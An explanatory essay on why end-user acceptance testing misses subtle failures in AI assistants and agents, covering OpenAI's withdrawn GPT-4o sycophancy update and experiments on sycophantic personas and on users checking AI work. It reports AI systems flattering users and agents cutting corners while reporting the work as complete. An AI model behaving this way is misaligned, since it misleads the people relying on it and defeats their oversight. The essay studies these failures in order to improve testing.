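# Why end-user acceptance testing misses subtle failures in AI assistants and agents

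## What user acceptance testing is and what it asks of users

User acceptance testing is the stage of software testing in which the people who will use a system try it on their own kind of work and say whether their organisation should adopt it. It usually follows testing by developers and specialists, and it leads to a sign-off, the recorded decision that the system has passed and may go into use. The practice developed around software with predictable results, such as payroll and stock-record systems. Many organisations now apply it to AI assistants, which answer questions and draft text, and to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Users can judge a good deal about such a system by trying it, but they are much less able to catch flattering answers, wrong answers that look right, and work that an agent skipped or faked.

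### Acceptance tests for ordinary software

*Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus for a professional certificate from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), divides testing into five levels. At the first, developers normally test single components in isolation. The next three test how the components work together, whether the whole system meets its specification, and how it connects to other systems. Acceptance testing, the fifth level, instead aims to demonstrate "readiness for deployment", which for ISTQB means that the system fulfils the user's business needs. ISTQB says the intended users should ideally do this testing themselves.

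A separate level of testing makes sense because a team can test every specified requirement, fix every defect it finds, and still deliver software that doesn't help anyone do their job. The University of Notre Dame's *User Acceptance Testing (UAT)*, a page of practical guidance, therefore assigns this testing to business users and the owners of the relevant process, who work in an environment close to the real one. They check, among other things, that reports show accurate totals, and the decision to go live depends on their verdict.

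*An Overview of Computer Software Acceptance Testing* (Wallace, 1986), written for the US National Bureau of Standards, distinguishes the levels of testing more sharply. Earlier tests look for errors, whereas the acceptance test is meant to show that the customer can accept the system, and any further errors it finds are a by-product. An organisation that runs only a user test is therefore relying on a test that wasn't designed mainly to find errors.

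The testers work from acceptance criteria, which ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines as the conditions a system must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised body accepts it. Legeard, Denoo and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Tester Specialist Syllabus Foundation Level Acceptance Testing*, want each criterion written as a statement that is either true or false. Wallace contrasts "multi-user", which is too vague to test, with "100 to 120 simultaneous users", which a team can check. The team then writes scripts from the criteria, often in a pattern of situation, action and expected result. For example, given an employee who worked 160 hours at £20 an hour, when the clerk runs the payroll, then gross pay comes to £3,200.

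Some teams add less structured tests. In exploratory sessions, a person who knows the work explores the system with only a short brief, while in beta tests, users try it at their own sites with no set procedure. Legeard and colleagues see value in both but warn against relying on beta tests alone, which are neither systematic nor measurable.

Testers often don't have the authority to sign off on the system. They file defect reports, and a business analyst may rate each defect by its effect on the business. Decision makers then receive a summary and can release the system as it is, release it with reservations, or reject it until someone fixes the critical defects. Wallace wanted the test plan to name the person with authority to sign off.

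User acceptance testing worked for ordinary software for two reasons. First, the same input almost always gives the same result, so a script that passes once gives the buyer evidence about every later run. Second, users can easily tell whether a result is right. A clerk can add up an invoice, or save a customer's record and reopen it to check that the address is there. Where the clerk might not know the right figure, the script supplies it.

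### What changes with an assistant or an agent

Neither property holds reliably for AI systems built on language models. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts traditional software, which has structured inputs and deterministic outputs, with agents whose behaviour varies and whose inputs and outputs are close to free-form. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, describes agents that call different tools on different runs of the same query. It suggests putting each query to the agent eight times and setting a pass mark, for example 85%, which would require at least seven correct runs. An agent that gets a query right five times in eight would fail this test, but a user who asks only once will more often than not see it work.

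In *Unpredictable Paths* (2025), the ServiceNow employee jason_estes draws on 14 years of experience with acceptance tests to point out that scripts also work poorly for agents. An agent chooses among many possible next steps at every turn, so nobody can list the meaningful paths in advance. A sign-off can also soon be out of date, because it covers only the version that people tried. Red Hat notes that a new prompt or an updated model can change an agent's behaviour without any change in the code.

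Often there is no known right answer either. A user who asks an assistant to summarise a lease has usually not read it, because the summary is meant to save them the reading. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026) accepts that AI systems will make some errors and that their acceptance criteria often have to be statistical, such as 95% accuracy for an image recogniser. Measuring accuracy requires someone to have the correct answers and count how often the system matches them, and a user's impression after a week of trying it out is a poor substitute.

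Agents pose a further difficulty because users see the result but not the steps that produced it. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of Open Interpreter, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. When they asked it to back up files from the current folder, it looked in the wrong place. To test such a request properly, someone has to put files in the folder beforehand and check for the copies afterwards. In this case, an error message also revealed the fault. If the agent had reported a successful backup, the user could have discovered the failure only by checking the folder or the activity log, a step-by-step record of what the agent did. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) includes such a log in its checklist for organisations preparing to deploy an agent, because without one they cannot debug failures later.

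### Flattery, silent errors and corner-cutting

Three kinds of failure exploit these gaps.

Flattery, usually called sycophancy by researchers, is agreeing with, praising or yielding to the user when an accurate answer would not. For example, a manager pastes in a business plan under which the company runs out of cash in the fourth month, and the assistant calls the plan compelling and ready for investors.

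A silent error is a mistake in a finished output that gives no visible sign, such as a crash or a failed check. For example, an assistant might summarise a lease in a clear, well-organised paragraph but give the notice period as three months when it is actually six.

Corner-cutting means skipping, faking or weakening part of a task while presenting it as done. For example, an employee asks an agent to check forty invoices against their purchase orders, and the agent opens ten invoices but reports that all forty match.

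Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, observed cases similar to the last two. They gave ten models sets of files modelled on public-service work, such as a city's budget round or a hospital's ward planning. In 600 runs, the agents were told to write a short text file summarising the files in the directory. They produced something in 86% of those runs but read the underlying records in only 50%, so in at least 36% of the runs they produced something without reading the records. The wording of the instruction may explain part of this, since a bare list of file names could pass for a summary of a directory. The silent errors are harder to explain away. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took up the pending problems in the records more often than any other model, but in 35% of its 60 runs it wrote a file that contradicted those records.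 Most of the ten models were small or already old when the study appeared, so the rates should not be applied to current products. But testers of current products are in the same position, because they have a finished file and someone has to go back to the records to find out what is wrong with it.

Flattery probably comes partly from how developers train these models. People compare or score sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rate highly. Raters mostly prefer accurate answers, but they can also prefer agreeable or confident ones, and the training then strengthens those qualities too.

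### Five conditions for a user test to stop a bad system

For a user acceptance test to keep a faulty system out, five things must all happen:

1. The failure occurs during the test.
2. It shows in what the tester sees.
3. The tester notices it.
4. The tester reports it.
5. The report counts in the decision.

Whether a failure appears during testing depends on how common it is and on what the testers try. Wallace warned that a developer may design tests around features known to work, and told customers to add stressful and unusual cases of their own. People who try out an assistant between meetings mostly test ordinary cases.

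Some failures leave nothing for the user to see. An agent that opened ten invoices may send exactly the same message as one that opened forty. A silent error in a lease summary does appear in the text, but only a reader who compares the summary with the lease can spot it.

Users may not notice a fault even when they can see it. People tend to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to overlook problems it doesn't point out, which psychologists call automation bias. Flattery also discourages checking, since a user who has just read that a plan is excellent has little reason to look for faults in it.

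Testers also don't report every failure they notice. ISTQB reminds them that people blame the bearer of bad news and that colleagues may take a defect report as criticism of their work. Failures go unreported even more easily with an assistant, because a user who gets a poor answer can rephrase the question, get a good one and move on without reporting the first.

The fifth condition is that the failure must count against the system when the team decides whether it passes. In one project that jason_estes describes, the team drew up a matrix with four ways for the agent to pass and one way to fail. Elsewhere, an agent proposed three actions, one of them wrong. The person reviewing the plan caught the mistake and had the agent redo it, and the team then argued at length over whether this was a pass. jason_estes thought the agent had been valuable. That may be a reasonable view of an agent that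 always waits for approval, but it means a failure can meet the first four conditions and still not count against the system. Because all five conditions must hold, the overall odds can be poor even when the odds at each step are fair.

### What users judge better than anyone else

Users still belong in testing despite the weaknesses described above, because the same five conditions are easy to meet for another class of problem. If a discharge letter has no field for the patient's allergies, a ward nurse will run into the gap on the first letter, see it on the screen, recognise it at once and complain. The complaint is hard to dismiss because the nurse is the authority on what the letter needs. Users are the best judges of whether a system fits the order in which they work, whether its wording suits the people who will read it, and which functions are missing. A developer may know none of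 this, even with a perfect specification. Legeard and colleagues make a related case for beta tests, arguing that real users in their own settings can find defects that every earlier level of testing missed.

### How organisations test AI systems now

A common arrangement is the user champion group, whose members volunteer or are picked by the organisation to try the system before general release. The research firm Forrester recommends such groups but warns that the main risk is filling them with enthusiasts who do not resemble the average user. Other organisations run traditional scripted trials, with a pass or fail for each case. Forrester also reports a series of calls about organisations that launched an agent with no testing at all. It considers having someone try every feature as an end user the bare minimum, enough to catch only the most obvious failures.

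Surveys suggest that teams building AI systems rely heavily on human judgement. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed the teams behind 20 more cases. They found that 74% of the deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation and that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks, relying instead on expert feedback or on comparing versions in live use. Human evaluation here covers more than user acceptance testing, and the sample probably overrepresents the researchers' professional networks.

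*AlphaEval* (2026) includes a smaller survey of 27 companies that sell AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and at 19 the developers did the testing as a side task. The acceptance test that ISTQB describes comes after four levels of technical testing, but the buyer of an AI product may be approving one that has had much less.

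## The flattering ChatGPT update that test users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. A small group of users had tried the update before its release and liked it. OpenAI then published a detailed account of its review process, so this is one of the few cases where outsiders can see how a faulty AI system passed each check.

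### Four reviews and a decision

OpenAI trains a ChatGPT update in two stages, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers first train the model on sample answers written by people or other models, then adjust it towards answers that score well. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

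Engineers had tested the changes in the update separately, and each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also thought users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding agreeable answers. Researchers disagree about how much training on human ratings contributes to such faults.

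Before a launch, OpenAI put each candidate model through four kinds of review. In offline evaluations, staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat and personality. In expert testing, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as OpenAI's published guidelines require. Safety evaluations mostly covered the harm a malicious user could do with the model, and a bad result could block a launch. Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of ordinary users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the old model.

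The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. No evaluation in the launch process measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Only the expert testers raised concerns. Several were worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

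A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, also points to a commercial motive. It reported that by that April, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Engineers had built many versions of the update and used evaluations to narrow them to a handful. In the A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the same investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled the team when the tests showed users coming back.

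### Where the warning was lost

An A/B test is not quite a user acceptance test, because nobody asks the participants for a verdict and they may not think of themselves as testers. But OpenAI used their reactions much as an organisation uses a pilot group's, and the five conditions for stopping a bad system apply to both kinds of test.

The flattery very probably appeared on users' screens during the trial, but they were badly placed to notice it. Praise for your own idea looks like a judgement of the idea until you have seen the same praise given to a bad one. Some users may have noticed anyway, but OpenAI was looking at totals, which don't distinguish someone who finds the praise excessive and the answer useful from someone who is simply pleased. OpenAI later conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. Detection by users therefore failed at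 the third or fourth condition, because either they didn't notice the flattery or they had no good way to report it.

The expert testers got further, because they noticed something and reported it, but their report didn't meet the fifth condition, which is that it count in the decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticises OpenAI for letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its experts, which he thinks was the biggest mistake. That seems right, but the form of the warning probably contributed. A feeling that something is slightly off is easy to overrule because it doesn't name any requirement that the model has broken. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so a tester who wrote that the model praised bad plans would have identified a breach of an existing rule.

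After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. A procurement team would call this a blocking criterion, a requirement the system must meet to be adopted, however well it scores elsewhere. OpenAI also began adding tests for flattery to its launch process and planned an optional early phase for users who want to give direct feedback. In August 2025 it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, so that it would not judge answers only by whether people liked them in the moment.

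### What wide use revealed

The public recognised the fault almost at once, which is evidence that ordinary users can detect flattery. OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see the problem clearly from its monitoring, which included user feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that users had spent the weekend posting examples on social media and complaining about the chatbot's new personality.

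The public found in a weekend a problem that the trial users had missed. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Flattery may well become more irritating with repetition, but a weekend is short, so other differences between the trial and the release probably mattered more.

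One difference was scale, as ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Among that many people, someone will try almost anything. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user that it was proud of them for coming off their medication. Another user said they had sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, and the chatbot appeared to reassure them. In one of Willison's (2025) favourite examples, a user proposed an obscene joke of a business, and ChatGPT called it genius and worth a $30,000 investment.

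The toaster and the joke business look like deliberate probes. A person who invents a terrible plan already knows the right answer, so they can recognise flattery without any expertise. Someone trying an assistant on real work is more likely to ask about a plan they believe in, so they expect praise.

A trial user normally sees only the answers to their own questions, but people on social media could compare dozens of answers given to strangers, and they had no stake in whether the praise was deserved. They could also explain what was wrong, which a thumbs rating doesn't require.

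The flattery probably drew complaints partly because it was so crude, and a milder version might have led to few. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the model's personality annoying. A company pilot with a few dozen staff resembles OpenAI's small trial more than the public release, unless its organisers encourage people to deliberately submit bad ideas and compare the answers.

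### One model with four personalities

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures from its trial, so the release can't show how closely users' approval follows accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the two under controlled conditions, using four personas of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts.

The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy first, point out errors and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason to change. The soft-sycophantic persona was instructed to begin with agreement and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona was instructed to agree with the user, never contradict them and back down whenever they objected. The baseline had no added instructions, so it is closest to what a customer gets by default.

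Naveed and Fain first asked each persona exam questions with no user opinion attached, and found almost no difference in knowledge. They then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong or alternative answer. This time the personas' results diverged. The table shows these results alongside ratings from 200 people in a separate experiment.

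| Persona | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective | Respect compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 |

*The last two columns give differences in points on a five-point scale, after statistical adjustment.*

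Each of the 200 people talked with one persona about stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated how much they agreed that the model had treated their view respectfully, that they trusted it and that they were satisfied with the conversation. Mean satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective persona and 4.41 for the baseline. Mean trust was 3.73 and 4.26, respectively.

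A score of 3.76 out of 5 is still favourable, so an organisation that only wanted satisfied users might have approved any of the four. The objective persona would lose mainly in a comparison between products. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference between the ratings of the baseline and the hard-sycophantic persona, although accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% with the first to 8.7% with the second. That is more troubling for an acceptance test, because a satisfaction survey would have given the buyer almost no warning of the drop.

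Extra flattery gained nothing over the baseline, perhaps because the baseline was already flattering. On one set of two-answer survey questions, a neutral model would match the user's stated view about half the time. The baseline matched it 71.7% of the time and the objective persona 54.8%. Naveed and Fain also asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark that the user really liked the piece. Excluding ties, the baseline's feedback was more positive with the remark in 94.7% of comparisons, against 65.2% for the objective persona. Paired prompts like these can expose flattery that can't be seen in a single answer, but a person who tries only the default model has nothing to compare it with.

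In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each draft after at least two rounds of feedback from their assigned persona. A separate language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and the final emails did not differ detectably in quality between personas. Naveed and Fain suggest that the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. This is still evidence that a flattering assistant may do little harm to simple, routine writing.

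Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the ratings. The objective persona was also instructed to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. And Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in debates that have no correct answer, so no participant had to choose between a wrong answer they liked and a correct one they didn't.

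### Agreement, tone and trust

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) helps to answer whether people object to disagreement itself or to the manner in which it is expressed. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which members of an online forum had judged them to be at fault. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. For 804 of these people, Cheng and colleagues also varied the style, making some replies warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

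Across the experiments, participants rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disagreeing ones. In the comparisons that Cheng and colleagues reported as percentages, trust was 6% to 9% higher with agreeing replies, and willingness to return for similar advice was 13% higher. A warm style alone made no significant difference to the quality ratings. Agreement can therefore raise approval on its own, so brusqueness is less likely to explain all of Naveed and Fain's result.

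The participants rarely seem to have taken the agreement as flattery, and many described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the 2025 preprint of the same study, Cheng and colleagues report that people mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot had agreed with them or not. Asking testers whether an assistant is objective may therefore reveal very little about the assistant. When Cheng and colleagues labelled a reply as coming from an AI rather than a person, participants trusted it less, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. Participants who received agreeing replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

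These experiments compare support with outright disapproval. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as support. Buyers seldom choose between such extremes, so the gap between two real products could be smaller.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model in its default state. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but those who had talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more. The default model's effects were close to those of the affirming chatbot, much as in Naveed and Fain's ratings. The answers about learning are encouraging for designers of user tests, because they suggest that people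 can report some of the value of being challenged when asked directly.

### When flattery spoils the work

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task whose outcome can be scored, unlike most relationship problems and policy debates, and collected users' opinions of the assistant in the same sessions. The study gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs each to repair. Each program contained four planted errors, such as a failure to shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each one.

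Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's misconceptions, which another model had worked out by comparing the student's questions with the solutions. One chatbot had instructions to validate whatever the student believed. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct mistakes.

With the correcting chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the flattering one, they achieved 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely among students, but the difference between the chatbots was significant. Students put mistaken ideas to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, but with the flattering one they spent much more of their time acting on bad advice. When one student asked about a problem the program didn't have, the chatbot confirmed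 the problem and supplied irrelevant code, which the student then used several more turns trying to run.

Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. When interviewers asked whether they had noticed any differences, 12 of the 24 said no. Another five mentioned differences such as formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything related to flattery. Among these novices, neither experience with chatbots nor knowledge of the subject predicted who would notice. A pilot group of enthusiastic AI users may therefore be no better at noticing.

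Some students blamed themselves. One thought they had done worse with the flattering chatbot because their questions were uninformed, and another believed it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Testers who blame themselves for a failure are unlikely to report it as a defect.

One student made the opposite mistake. The correcting chatbot rightly told them that a program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned its training data too closely to cope with new cases. The student, already convinced otherwise, ignored the advice and gave the chatbot a low mark for reliability. In an acceptance test, that mark would be a false alarm, and it would count against the better of the two systems.

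The students did give the correcting chatbot higher marks for helping them consider alternative ideas, and after using it they were more likely to believe that their program had improved. As with Hall and Hart's question about learning, the difference appeared in answers to specific questions but not general ones. The study had only 24 students and its results were only modestly significant, so this is little more than a promising lead for people who write test questionnaires.

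Bo and colleagues also found in preliminary trials that flattery depends on what the user asks. When students only asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved alike, because there was no stated belief to agree with. The researchers therefore had students write down their hypotheses before the chat and encouraged them to start from those. Testers who ask only open questions may never trigger the failure, in which case the test fails the first of the five conditions.

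An ordinary assistant doesn't have a hidden helper that knows the solutions, and few vendors would tell a product to validate every mistake, so the gap between 5% and 49% is not an estimate for products on the market. The students were also at a disadvantage compared with most acceptance testers, because their job was to repair a program, and Bo and colleagues didn't tell them that the chatbots differed or ask them to look for faults in the assistant.

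## Two experiments in which users looked for errors in AI work

The students who repaired programs with a flattering chatbot had no reason to suspect it. Acceptance testers usually know that they are judging a system, which may help them find more errors. But knowing that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough, because most people seem to know it already. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness of such mistakes. Many respondents also said they checked the output, for example against other online sources.

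Unlike a survey, an experiment can show whether those checks work, because researchers can give people AI output with known errors and count how many they find. Two experiments did this, one with business users who couldn't program and one with people who could.

### Marketing staff reviewing data analyses

For *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. An organisation might well choose people like these to test an AI data analyst.

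Each participant reviewed eight analyses of the same 27 weeks of sales and marketing figures from a hypothetical TV company. For each analysis, the language model Llama 3.1 wrote and ran a program, then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. Participants saw only the explanation. The researchers had checked every explanation against the code and corrected any mismatches, so the remaining flaws were in the analytical approach, and a reader who couldn't program might still find them.

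Virk and Liu did a lot to make the participants suspicious. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI's methods or results "often have mistakes", some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, including any steps the AI had left out. The three best reviewers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

One task asked how far sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, so its analysis couldn't show whether another price, such as $850 or $1,150, would have been better. A reader could see this by comparing the answer with the question, without knowing any statistics. Five of the ten participants noticed the error.

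That was one of the easier flaws. Participants did not catch any flaw consistently. Many were spotted by only one person, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. For instance, when asked to find the best level for each factor that drives sales, the AI considered only levels that the company had already tried. Nobody pointed out that this excluded the obvious option of spending more on advertising than ever before. Most participants also accepted an explanation of sudden sales peaks that ignored holidays, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing.

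The participants had some ability to assess technical material, since 72% of the flaws they found involved it. A chief marketing officer complained that one analysis offered no data or illustration to support its results. The AI had reported a prediction error of about 134 million, in squared units that few managers could interpret. Other comments were more general. For example, a marketing associate approved of comparing two models but didn't examine how the AI had compared them. One manager objected that the AI should have used more data for testing than for training, which is the reverse of normal practice. In an acceptance test, that comment would probably have been recorded as a defect.

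Virk and Liu conclude that participants had difficulty applying knowledge or critical thinking in an unfamiliar technical setting. That fits the holiday example. A marketer would probably mention holidays at once if a colleague asked why sales had jumped, but in the experiment marketers had to think of them while following someone else's account of a statistical method.

### Errors that leave nothing on the page

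Participants found wrong statements more often than missing elements. In one task, the AI had to create new variables to help predict sales. It left out the delayed effect of advertising, among other things, and no participant named any of the missing variables.

*From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on legal AI, explains why omissions are harder to catch. A lawyer can look up a citation in a draft and discover that the case doesn't exist. But if the draft leaves out the ruling that decides the matter, nothing in the text reveals the gap, and the lawyer has to repeat the research the tool was supposed to do. *From Process to Evidence* therefore argues that reviewing the output can't be enough, even in principle. This is slightly overstated, because a lawyer who already knows the ruling may well notice that it is missing. But testers often use an assistant because they don't already know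 what the answer should contain.

*Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes an experiment in which people inspecting spreadsheets also detected omissions much less often than other errors. AI reviewers have similar trouble. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions.

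However, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a study in which doctors reviewing clinical notes caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They infer that missing omissions is a weakness of AI judges rather than of reviewing in general. Another possible explanation is that doctors know what a clinical note should contain, such as allergies and medication, and can look for each item, whereas an analysis of sales drivers has no standard contents. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges detected more omissions when they first listed the facts from a consultation and then looked for each one in the note. A list might also help human testers, although Fox and colleagues didn't test this.

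### Whether a clearer layout helps

Virk and Liu wondered whether participants had overlooked the AI's decisions because the decisions were buried in paragraphs or because participants couldn't think of alternatives. They recruited another 18 people by the same criteria and showed them new answers divided into clear steps. For half of the tasks each person saw, every step also came with two alternative methods. Nine people saw each version of each task.

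With the stepwise layout, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested only one price. With the alternatives added, four of nine noticed, compared with five of ten in the original study. A single price is probably easier to spot when it has its own step, and the technical alternatives may have made it harder to see. Two participants complained that the alternatives were too technical or too focused on method.

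These differences amount to only three or four people, so chance could explain them. It was also the only flaw for which the stepwise layout alone made a substantial difference. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Reading the alternatives may have made people think harder.

A clearer layout can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price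 and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three arrived at the correct saving.

In the last study, participants judged finished answers using either the agent's ordinary record of its steps or a new display. The display listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met each one, and set out the agent's assumptions with links to the evidence. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the ordinary record and 77% with the new display, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary record. The researchers suspect that the display's green ticks raised confidence. Some ticks were wrong because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met.

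Participants in these studies often defended a wrong approval by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry one out badly, as one did when it guessed the ticket price.

Virk and Liu's samples were very small, and Llama 3.1 is now an old model. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, though any it did make might be harder to spot. Virk and Liu acknowledge that the participants might have found more errors in data from their own companies.

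### Programmers checking a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave their 36 participants the code and the means to test it, whereas the marketing staff could only read an explanation. Six participants rated themselves as beginners in Python, able to write simple scripts, while 23 were intermediate and seven advanced.

Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent got two right. In another two, its code failed the automated checks, and a comment explained the fault. The remaining two each contained a silent error that the checks didn't catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass the checks before they submitted it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

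Participants easily found the visible failures. They fixed the silent errors in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%), which can serve as a rough estimate when calculating what a user test would catch.

One function had to add up each member's charges. Approved charges should increase the total, refunds should reduce it, and cancelled charges should not count. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. If a member paid £40 and was later refunded in full, the total should be zero, but this code would give £40.

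Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent error.

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a check beyond the compulsory ones | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 11 | 19 | 30 |
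| Fixed the error | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed the error by another route | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In six tasks, participants relied on the compulsory checks alone. In another 23, they added only checks that didn't target a particular requirement, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Neither would necessarily expose the refund error.

In 40 tasks, participants tested something that the requirements gave them reason to worry about. But even a sensible test can miss an error. Someone who enters a cancelled charge will see the program correctly ignore it and learn nothing about refunds, while entering the £40 charge and its refund would expose the error immediately. In five tasks, participants checked a plausible risk that was unrelated to the actual error.

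Participants produced revealing evidence of this kind in 35 tasks. In five of those, they didn't realise that it showed a fault. In four more, they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

Of the 43 errors that participants failed to fix, 34 never showed up in any result they produced, because nobody had run an example that would expose them. Only someone able to spot these errors by reading the code could have found them. The tests mostly failed to meet the second of the five conditions for a user test to work, which is that the failure shows in what the tester sees. Extra testing time does little good unless testers think to try the right case, such as a refund.

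Unlike these programmers, who had to fix the errors, acceptance testers only need to report them. Counting the four errors that participants recognised but couldn't fix raises the catch rate to 32 of 71, or 45%.

### How much depends on the error

The refund error was the easiest of the six. The table lists the other five, with participants' average confidence that their finished code met all the requirements.

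| Purpose of the function | Silent error | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merged back-to-back classes as well | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left out members at any class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading in the file, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
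| Order a waiting list | Used a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
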